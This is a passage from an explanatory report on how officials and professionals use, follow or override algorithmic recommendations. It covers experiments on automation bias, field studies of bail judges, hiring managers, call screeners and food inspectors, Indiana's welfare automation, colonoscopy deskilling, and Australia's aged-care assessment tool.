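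The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert. They could not test that explanation because they had no measurements of civil servants from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone would suggest.

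In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers did trust and follow advice that suited them, though it had to suit their professional intuition rather than a stereotype. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. The researchers see a benefit, because such officers can correct a faulty recommendation, and a drawback, because it will be hard to correct a biased officer with a fair system.

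Combining an official's judgement with automated recommendations is pointless if she accepts every recommendation or only those she already agrees with. In the first case she reproduces all the machine's errors, and in the second she makes exactly the decisions she would have made alone, with the same noise.

### Professionals supervising a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether experienced staff would stop a system from discriminating. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed experimental money worth about €4.30,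 which an investment tripled, and chose how much to repay the lender. The researchers therefore knew how productive each applicant was and how much each repaid.

They used these results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a somewhat lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were about 91 to 92 per cent accurate, and the fair ones 84.5 per cent. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers did not keep back a separate set of applicants for a final test.

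In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They told the professionals who had a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

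The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

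Yet the advice changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they discriminated slightly against men. This bias disappeared when they used the fair model. The generic model led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

A model can clearly affect discrimination even when recruiters comply with it only weakly, because small influences add up over many decisions. In an invented example, recruiters choose between a man and a woman 10,000 times, and without the model would choose each sex half the time. If the model shifts their choices five percentage points towards men, men get 500 more jobs and women 500 fewer, though no recruiter would notice the shift in a dozen decisions.

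The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, but to the same degree whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends that organisations monitor the decisions that people and AI make together, as well as testing the AI for bias. A company that only certified the fair model would have missed the bias over nationality.

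The design left out the main reason for having a person check the result. The professionals saw the same characteristics that the generic models used, so they had no extra facts to correct a bad recommendation. The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who thought their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so an overseer may let discrimination pass if it suits the company.

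### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of −0.23 means the combination scored just under a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average.

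| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
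| The same, when people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI helped people considerably, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone than the two did together. If the law requires a person to decide, the first row applies, and it supports giving that person an AI. If an organisation may automate fully, it should consider the fifth row before adding a human check to a system that is already more accurate than its staff.

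Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

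A rough estimate of that difference in selection assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's and that participants keep their answer when both are right. In the hotel task, exactly one of the two would then be right in about 48 per cent of cases. To reach an overall accuracy of 69 per cent, participants would have had to choose the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases, whereas always following the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of them. In the bird task, exactly one would be right in about 36 per cent of cases. Participants would have had to choose correctly in about 86 per cent of those, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves. These figures are only a guide, because some images and reviews are hard for everyone and people's errors therefore probably overlap with the AI's.

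Designers often try to help people choose when to follow an AI by showing them the reasons for its advice or a confidence level. Across the experiments, neither made a significant difference to the combined performance of the person and the AI. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but still made little use of the advice.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI in advance might produce better results. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each a separate part of the task beforehand. Their average effect was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is not yet known whether this arrangement works better.

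The averages do not predict what will happen in a particular office, because 97.7 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier. More organisations will be in the situation in the fifth row of the table, where adding a person lowered performance, as newer systems overtake people at more tasks, provided that people have not become better at spotting the machine's mistakes. Experiments with current systems would need to check that assumption.

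### Allowing small adjustments

People who distrust an algorithm may accept it if they can change its answer a little. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants made forecasts for money and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. According to the abstract, they were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

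The gain came from getting people to use the algorithm at all. People who would otherwise have relied on their own weaker forecasts ended up close to the algorithm's. This does not show that their adjustments improved the forecasts, and a tight limit on adjustments would keep them from making the forecasts much better or worse.

Limiting the size of adjustments also limits how much noise assessors can bring back. In the earlier example of funding levels for care at home, the rule had a mean squared error of 0.61 and unaided assessors had 1.0. Suppose assessors may move the rule's result by up to a quarter of a level. Two assessors looking at the same person can then differ by at most half a level. If their adjustments are unrelated to the person's needs and average zero, they add at most 0.25², or about 0.06, to the rule's error, bringing it to at most about 0.67. Even if every assessor raised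 the result by the full quarter when it was already half a level too high, the error would be 0.75² + 0.6² = 0.92, still below that of unaided assessors.

The drawback affects people whom the rule places far from the correct level. If the rule places someone 1.8 levels too low, the largest permitted correction would still leave them at least 1.55 levels too low. Limited adjustment therefore keeps most of the consistency but does little for the unusual cases that are the best reason for allowing overrides.

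It also cannot help Anna Berg, because her brother either belongs to her household or does not. For yes/no decisions, an agency would have to limit the number of overrides instead. If officials could change 2 per cent of results, at least 98 per cent would still match the rule, and an official could correct a serious mistake completely. But she would need to use her few overrides on the right claims, and a claimant whose case came up after she had used them all would have good reason to complain.

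Participants in these forecasting studies were free to reject the algorithm. An agency can order its staff to use one, so their consent matters less. But an order doesn't guarantee real use, because staff who distrust the program can still choose what to type into it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The experiments described so far take the machine's rule as given. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper by Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti, Lisa Shay and John Nelson, describes an experiment on how people write such rules. Hartzog and Conti presented it at Stanford Law School in 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers chose speeding because it looks easy to automate. A computer only has to compare two numbers, and the driver's intentions do not matter.

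The Oxford Uehiro Centre, an institute for practical ethics, describes an experiment in which a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the speeding violations and issue mock tickets. For the same drive, the programs' results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had to settle questions that a police officer with a speed gun rarely faces. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers on whether a driver who stays over the limit for many readings in a row has committed one offence or many. They also asked whether speeding for longer should count as more serious.

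An invented record shows how the answers change the number of tickets. The limit is 50 km/h and the sensor records 49, 51, 52, 50, 53, 56, 57, 54, 49, 51, 48 and 50. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues seven tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as a single offence issues three. With a tolerance of 5 km/h the second program issues one ticket, and with a tolerance of 10 km/h it issues none. Each version applies the same limit to the same data and treats all drivers consistently.

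An agency that commissions a single program never sees this variation, because the program applies one programmer's reading of the law to every driver. The agency would do better to have two teams write the program independently and run both versions on old records. Wherever the results differed, its lawyers would know that a programmer had made a choice the law left open.

One group of programmers in the experiment worked from a design specification that lawyers had reviewed. Their results still varied, but less. The programmers had no legal training, and a real traffic authority would test its program before using it, so the full range of results probably overstates the danger in practice. But a speed limit is among the clearest rules an agency could want to automate, and a programmer who has to define "household" has many more choices to make.

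### Making inspectors more consistent without a machine

Noise can also be reduced without automation. Ho's *Does peer review work?* reports a randomised trial among food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington, who had to judge for themselves whether what they found in a kitchen broke the health code. The county, which includes Seattle, has about 11,000 permitted food establishments, according to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*.

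The department assigned half of its inspectors at random to peer review. According to *Physician, Review Thyself!* in the Yale Journal on Regulation, these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns leading the inspections, but each scored the violations independently. The department then used the differences between their scores to identify which violations caused the most confusion and to train staff on them.

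The joint visits were, in effect, a noise audit in real kitchens, and inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Ho then compared more than 28,000 ordinary inspections that inspectors in the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 per cent and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors.

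The trial measured consistency more directly than correctness. Some inspectors may have recorded more violations because they had learned to recognise real hazards, which would have made the public safer, but others may only have become stricter about minor faults. The comparison may also understate the effect, because the two groups worked in the same department and may have talked to each other.

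Peer review takes staff time, though less than having two people decide every case. If inspectors work five days a week and spend one of them in pairs, each pair does nine days' worth of inspections instead of ten. The department therefore loses about a tenth of the participants' capacity until the programme ends and they go back to working alone. Inspectors can still act on something odd they see behind the counter, which they could not do if a program calculated the score from a fixed list of answers.

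### Conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory

Ho's inspectors were doing their normal jobs, but most participants in the other experiments were not. In the Joint Research Centre's study, human-resources professionals earned an average of €6.00 and bankers €4.40, and the applicants had no real job or loan to lose. An official whose mistake could make someone lose her home might check the file more carefully, or she might accept the computer's answer because it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, which supports the first possibility. But if the official has to answer to her manager for every override, that accountability could make her more likely to accept the computer's answer.

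Workload probably matters too. Studies suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on automated advice. Gaudeul and colleagues found aversion among professionals who made 12 choices in one sitting, with no queue of cases waiting. An official with forty files to clear before the weekend could show automation bias instead.

Experiments are too short for participants to form habits. An official who uses a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases may see months of correct results and stop checking. Experimenters cannot easily reproduce this, because a participant who decides 12 cases with such a system has only an 11 per cent chance of seeing an error. To get enough errors to study, they need a system that fails often or a great many cases. In the hotel and bird tasks, the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time, which is often enough to keep participants suspicious.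 By contrast, the Dutch student-grant officers who routinely pressed the accept button had worked with their program day after day.

Results from one group may not apply to another. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence in one sample but not among civil servants. Military training may also affect the results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the United States Military Academy with those in the general public.

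The hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment is knowledge that only the person on the spot has. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, which leaves out work where the machine cannot get the necessary facts. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could not phone an applicant or ask about a gap in her employment. Researchers could test the use of such knowledge by hiding a decisive fact, such as the flat that Anna Berg's brother keeps in another town, and letting participants find it if they thought to ask. They would learn how often people look for such facts and how well they use them, but not how often real claims contain any.

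## What field studies and surveys found where discretion was kept, narrowed or removed

Studies in real offices include the private facts that experiments leave out, but researchers can seldom choose at random which officials may override a system. They rely instead on chance events, such as a program reaching one office before another, or on differences between colleagues who do the same job. Because the offices or colleagues may also differ in other ways, much of the work in these studies is ruling out other explanations.

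### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days, and they had spent their first several weeks in paid training. A testing company gave the firms an online questionnaire about applicants' skills, personality and fit for the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Hiring managers saw the score but could still hire whomever they preferred.

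Because the test was introduced at different locations at different times, the researchers could compare recruits hired with and without it, while allowing for lasting differences between locations and general changes over time. Across nearly 266,000 hires, they estimated that the test made recruits stay about a quarter longer. The scores were clearly useful, but managers who went against them might still have had better information.

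The researchers counted an exception each time one of 445 managers hired an applicant over one with a higher score. They divided each manager's total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose six green applicants and four lower-scoring yellow applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over four greens, which makes four exceptions. If she had hired three yellows, she would have passed over six greens for each of them, making 18. Her exception rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22 per cent, which was the average in the study.

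Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time, which suggests that managers did not always know better than the test when they made exceptions. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test.

This pattern could have innocent explanations. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the pattern held even where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes that explanation less likely. A manager might also have noticed that the green applicants in a particular month were weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14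 per cent longer than the red. Those passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, but that difference is too uncertain to mean much.

The researchers also considered whether managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms that recorded it. They accept that some managers may have valuable knowledge, and that judgement could matter more in skilled work or in teams. The recruits in this study each worked alone on essentially one task.

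### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and a few did better

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. These judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

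A judge's mistakes are difficult to measure because court records show when a released defendant fails to appear, but not whether a detained defendant would have appeared if released. To address this problem, the researchers developed quasi-experimental methods, which use chance differences in ordinary cases instead of random assignment by an experimenter.

Suppose, for example, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. An algorithm would also have released 80, but it would have detained ten of the people she released and released ten of those she detained. Three of the first ten missed court. The other ten were detained, so nobody can observe what they would have done. But suppose that similar defendants came before more lenient judges, more or less by chance, and that one in ten of those released missed court. The algorithm's choices would then have led to 12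 − 3 + 1 = 10 missed dates, two fewer than the judge's. The calculation fails if the defendants were not similar, for instance because the lenient judges had seen something reassuring in court.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers have suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, after reading that a released defendant committed a violent crime, a judge might detain the next few people who resemble him, even though his crime is no evidence of what they would do.

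A court might therefore want to reserve overrides for its best judges, but it could mistake luck for skill when choosing them. If 100 judges each made 50 overrides in a year and had an even chance of getting each one right, about ten of them would be right at least 30 times. Those ten would look skilled, but the next year they would be right only about half the time, on average. To tell skill from luck, the court would need many overrides per judge, or evidence that the same judges did well in a later period.

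Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so public pressure did not improve their decisions about when to override the algorithm.

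The advice may also protect the judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. She considers the results consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends. This fits the possibility, left open by the laboratory work, that accountability leads people to follow advice to avoid blame.

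### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Overrides worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether the county should investigate hotline reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. In 2016 the county gave screeners a tool that uses county records on the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

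For a time, a technical fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reconstructed the scores the tool should have shown and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

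This is a harder test than most experiments because the staff were doing their real jobs and nobody had planted the errors. Screeners could also catch the tool's errors because they heard everything the caller said, none of which the tool used, and could look up the family's history. A low score for a family with a long record of serious reports would look odd to a screener who had just read the file.

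However, the researchers measured screeners' decisions against the tool's own corrected score. Their comparison shows that screeners could often tell when the tool had malfunctioned, but not that they could improve on it when it worked. It also provides little evidence about whether they would notice a biased formula applied to correct inputs, since no discrepancy in the file would reveal the bias.

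### Why overrides helped in one office and did harm in another

Hiring managers, judges and call screeners all had information that the algorithm lacked, so extra information cannot be enough to improve on its decisions. Its relevance matters more. A caller's account of a child's injuries bears directly on whether the child is in danger. An interview is weaker evidence of whether a candidate will still be doing data entry in six months. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident in their ability to judge candidates. The few successful bail judges seem to have been better at telling relevant facts from vivid but irrelevant ones.

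To get better at making exceptions, people need to learn how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they had hired, so they had few chances to discover that their favourites left early. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could give managers more feedback or tie their pay more closely to results. A judge gets feedback only about the defendants she released, which could teach her to be stricter without making her more accurate.

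The studies also measure success differently. Job tenure is a sensible measure for a firm that loses recruits within weeks, but a manager who rejected an applicant rated green for bullying a receptionist would get no credit for it. Counting missed court dates leaves out what detention does to a defendant's job and family. An override can therefore count as a mistake on the researchers' measure even if it served a purpose that the organisation values but did not record.

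Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined algorithms in different conditions. Hoffman and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues studied algorithms that were working, while De-Arteaga and colleagues studied one that was malfunctioning. Overrides might do slight harm in most months but much good in a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff overrides add ten errors in a normal month but prevent 300 in a month when the system is faulty. Overrides then reduce errors overall if a fault occurs in more than one month in 31, or about once every two and a half years. An organisation that measured its overrides only during a year without faults would conclude that it should abolish them.

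### Staff who could still depart from the system but seldom did

Many systems leave officials the final say but make it awkward to use. In 2018 the Dutch food and product safety authority, whose inspectors visit restaurants, slaughterhouses and farms, began to introduce a program called INSPECT. Inspectors who used it entered what they had seen, and the program generated a verdict, which could include a fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

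The survey for de Boer and Raaphorst's *Automation and discretion* (2021) went to all 1,153 inspectors that autumn. The researchers analysed 549 complete responses, 82 of them from inspectors who worked with INSPECT. They expected the program to make inspectors feel less free and, as a result, become stricter. They also expected users to pay less attention to explaining the rules and to what other people thought.

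INSPECT users reported slightly less discretion and leaned more towards what the researchers call a legal style, which means applying rules rigidly and stressing sanctions. But almost none of the change in style came through the inspectors' sense of having less discretion. Multiplying the link from the program to perceived discretion (−0.086 in standardised units) by the link from perceived discretion to legal style (0.014) gives an indirect effect of about −0.001, compared with a total effect of 0.096.

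Contrary to the researchers' prediction, users were also somewhat more likely to consider others' views, such as how fellow inspectors apply a protocol. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that having to fill in a program steers inspectors towards rules and routines, which may explain both changes. They also suggest that following the law closely and doing as colleagues do can both make inspections more consistent. If so, an agency that only asked its staff whether they still felt free could miss a change in how they enforced the law.

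The results are fragile. The effects on perceived discretion and on attention to others' views were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only one question measured perceived discretion. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from getting the agency's records of who used INSPECT, so they asked the inspectors whether they used it. They surveyed the inspectors only once, so those who received the program first may already have been stricter before they used it. The survey could not be repeated once the program had settled in, because the minister cancelled INSPECT in April 2019 over its cost and poor project management.

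Evidence from other agencies is mostly qualitative. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that discretion shrank most where agencies already sorted people into standard categories. In Poland's public employment service, which assigned unemployed people to groups by computer, staff overrode the result in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. This low rate might mean that the assignments were good, or that staff left errors uncorrected. If the computer had put, say, 10 per cent of people in the wrong group, more than 6 per cent would have stayed there even if every override had been correct.

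Staff in other services also worked around their automated systems. Portuguese employment counsellors kept relying on their own judgement and sometimes accepted the computer's result only to justify a decision or satisfy a requirement. The model they used was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010. In a US child-welfare agency, 80 per cent of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise, and some caseworkers altered the scores they entered to get higher foster care payments.

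Help from a computer did not always improve people's work. In the only court study that Putri and Syahrina include, paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision 67 per cent of the time without the system and 48 per cent with it. The judges still made the final decision, so the fall in accuracy affected the preparation of a case more than its result.

The review's comparisons between sectors need caution because thirteen of its studies concern welfare and public health, while only one concerns policing and one the courts. Its finding that police officers keep the most discretion rests on a single Dutch study of advice on national security, in which decision-makers insisted that they would not become rubber-stampers. The review also used only one database and included only free-to-read articles in English.

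### Indiana after the caseworkers

Until 2007, people in Indiana who needed food stamps, cash assistance or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) dealt with a caseworker in their county. The state then hired a group of companies led by IBM to process cases through call centres and a website. The new system had reached about two-thirds of the counties when the state stopped its expansion and cancelled the contract in 2009.

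In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used linked records covering nearly 3 million recipients to compare counties that had automated with counties where local caseworkers had stayed in charge. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent in food stamps, 24 per cent in cash assistance and 4 per cent in Medicaid.

Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between the programmes to recertification, in which people already receiving a benefit prove that they still qualify. As a hypothetical example, if 5 per cent of eligible recipients lost their benefit at each recertification because of paperwork, a programme that checked once a year would lose 5 per cent of them in that year, and one that checked twice would lose almost 10 per cent.

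Automation also changed who received help. The new applicants it kept out tended to be less needy, while the existing recipients who lost their benefits tended to be more needy. These changes partly cancel out in the average need of everyone enrolled, so an official who looked only at that average could have missed both.

Enrolment is an imperfect measure of whether decisions were right, since some of those who left may not have qualified. Ineligibility is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though, given the loss of needier recipients. It is harder to tell which part of the reform did the damage, because Indiana removed the caseworker who knew the family and could ring about a missing payslip at the same time as it introduced call centres and a new way of handling documents. The results are strong evidence against this particular reform, but they do not show what would have happened if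 Indiana had automated the calculations and kept caseworkers to deal with incomplete files.

### Doctors who worked without AI after getting used to it

Indiana could in principle rehire its caseworkers, but that would help little if they had forgotten how to do the job. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose their skills in this way. Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI programs can mark suspected adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

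*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, whether doctors used AI for an examination depended on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

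The doctors may have come to rely on the program to direct their attention, but the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the rate before the centres introduced AI. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A comparison with doctors at similar centres that never introduced AI, over the same months, would help to separate these possibilities.

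Even if AI caused the entire fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill that each of these doctors had built up over more than 2,000 examinations. They seem at least as likely to have changed their habits as to have lost the ability. An organisation that plans to rely on its staff when a system fails needs to know which has happened, because the remedies differ. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen might recover within days of being reminded, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining.

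### What people want when the decision is about them

People subject to decisions tend to prefer that a human makes them, though not in every setting. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 online participants in the United States one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable it would be for employees, or for an automated system, to make the assessment. The table gives the share who found each option at least somewhat acceptable.

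| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Length of prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Health-insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for a human decision-maker was statistically significant in every scenario except insurance. It was large for hiring and mortgages but small for prison sentences, where fewer than half of the participants found even the human acceptable. Participants valued a human's ability to look beyond the numbers, for instance when a young adult or an immigrant had no long credit history. They also worried that employees might be prejudiced, under pressure to meet quotas or in a bad mood. They saw speed, consistency and freedom from emotion as the advantages of automation.

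Hiring was one of the areas where survey participants most strongly preferred human decision-makers, but Hoffman and colleagues found that managers did harm there when they overruled a test. Participants said that only a human could judge an applicant's soft skills, and a manager who overrules a test might give much the same reason for doing so. The two results are compatible, because the survey asked what people would accept and the field study measured how long recruits stayed. An applicant might also reasonably prefer an interviewer she can try to persuade, even if a test would be more accurate.

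When Bosri and colleagues asked some of the participants to weigh accuracy against equal treatment, 80 per cent of those given the prison scenario chose one of the more accurate options, and 45 per cent accepted strong favouritism towards one group to get the most accurate result. However, the questionnaire used brunettes as its example of a favoured group, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned race.

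In many agencies, a person now decides with a machine's advice, an arrangement that a choice between a person and a machine also leaves out. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* with a scenario about illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had planned. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists. One worried that a database might be out of date and wanted someone to check it, as Anna Berg might want someone to ask about her brother's registration.

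The researchers then showed 223 online participants one of several versions of the system. In some, the AI assessed a reported property and its result led directly to a warning letter. In others, the AI flagged the property and a civil servant used her own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated the versions with the civil servant higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point fairness scale. Whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated a probability made no significant difference by itself.

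On average, participants rated both versions as unkind. On a scale from −3 to +3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without her. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the public sector, since people cannot take their business to another municipality. Participants may also have thought a warning letter was too harsh, whoever sent it.

Earlier studies had found little or no benefit from adding a person. Yurrita and colleagues suggest the person's role as one explanation. People may care more about whether a human really decides than about whether one is present. Participants in the earlier studies mostly read about someone who supervised an AI's decisions, in some cases only those the AI was unsure about. In the rental scenario, nothing happened until the civil servant had made her own decision.

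If so, their approval depends on a description that may not match what the office does. Participants read that the civil servant would use her own judgement, but they could not check whether she did. An agency whose staff depart from the computer in fewer than 4 per cent of cases could truthfully give the same description. Amsterdam had not yet put its system into use when the study was done, so there was no record of how often its officials disagreed with the flag.

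## An official investigation of Australia's aged-care assessment tool

In Australia, an official formally decides how much funding an older person gets for care at home, but since 1 November 2025 the official has had to adopt the level that an algorithm calculates. The programme, Support at Home, helps pay for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. A Senate committee has questioned the officials responsible, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated them, and their department has released internal documents, so the record of why the government removed an override and what critics think went wrong is unusually full.

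### Why the department wanted less discretion

Greg Pugh, who heads home support at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, gave the reasons at a Senate hearing in Canberra on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*). He said assessors had so much discretion under the old system that people with similar clinical needs often received vastly different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, he said about 20 to 25 per cent of packages approved in 2024–25 were at level four, the highest of the old levels, but the share was as high as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions.

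Part of that gap could be legitimate. Assessors ought to approve more large packages in a region where residents put off asking for help until they are very frail. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package money as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed, though money can also go unspent because local providers lack staff. A noise audit could have shown how much of the gap came from the assessors. The department could have run one in 2022, when Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people, by sending each actor to several assessors. Even without an audit, the department had good reason to look for a more consistent method, because some jurisdictions were approving top packages at two to three times the national rate.

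### From the interview to a funding level

It chose the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached. An assessor interviews the older person, which can take up to three hours when their needs are complex. About 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone. The questionnaire includes 11 standard, clinically validated tests, covering areas such as memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor uses those that suit the person's circumstances.

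Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers the person's functional abilities, and the second how well their current help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", complications that make the person harder to support than someone with the same abilities and help. For example, a hypothetical widower can dress himself but cannot shower or cook. The first layer counts those limits. His daughter cooks for him every evening, so the second layer counts that need as met. If he also has a complication covered by the third layer, his funding may rise.

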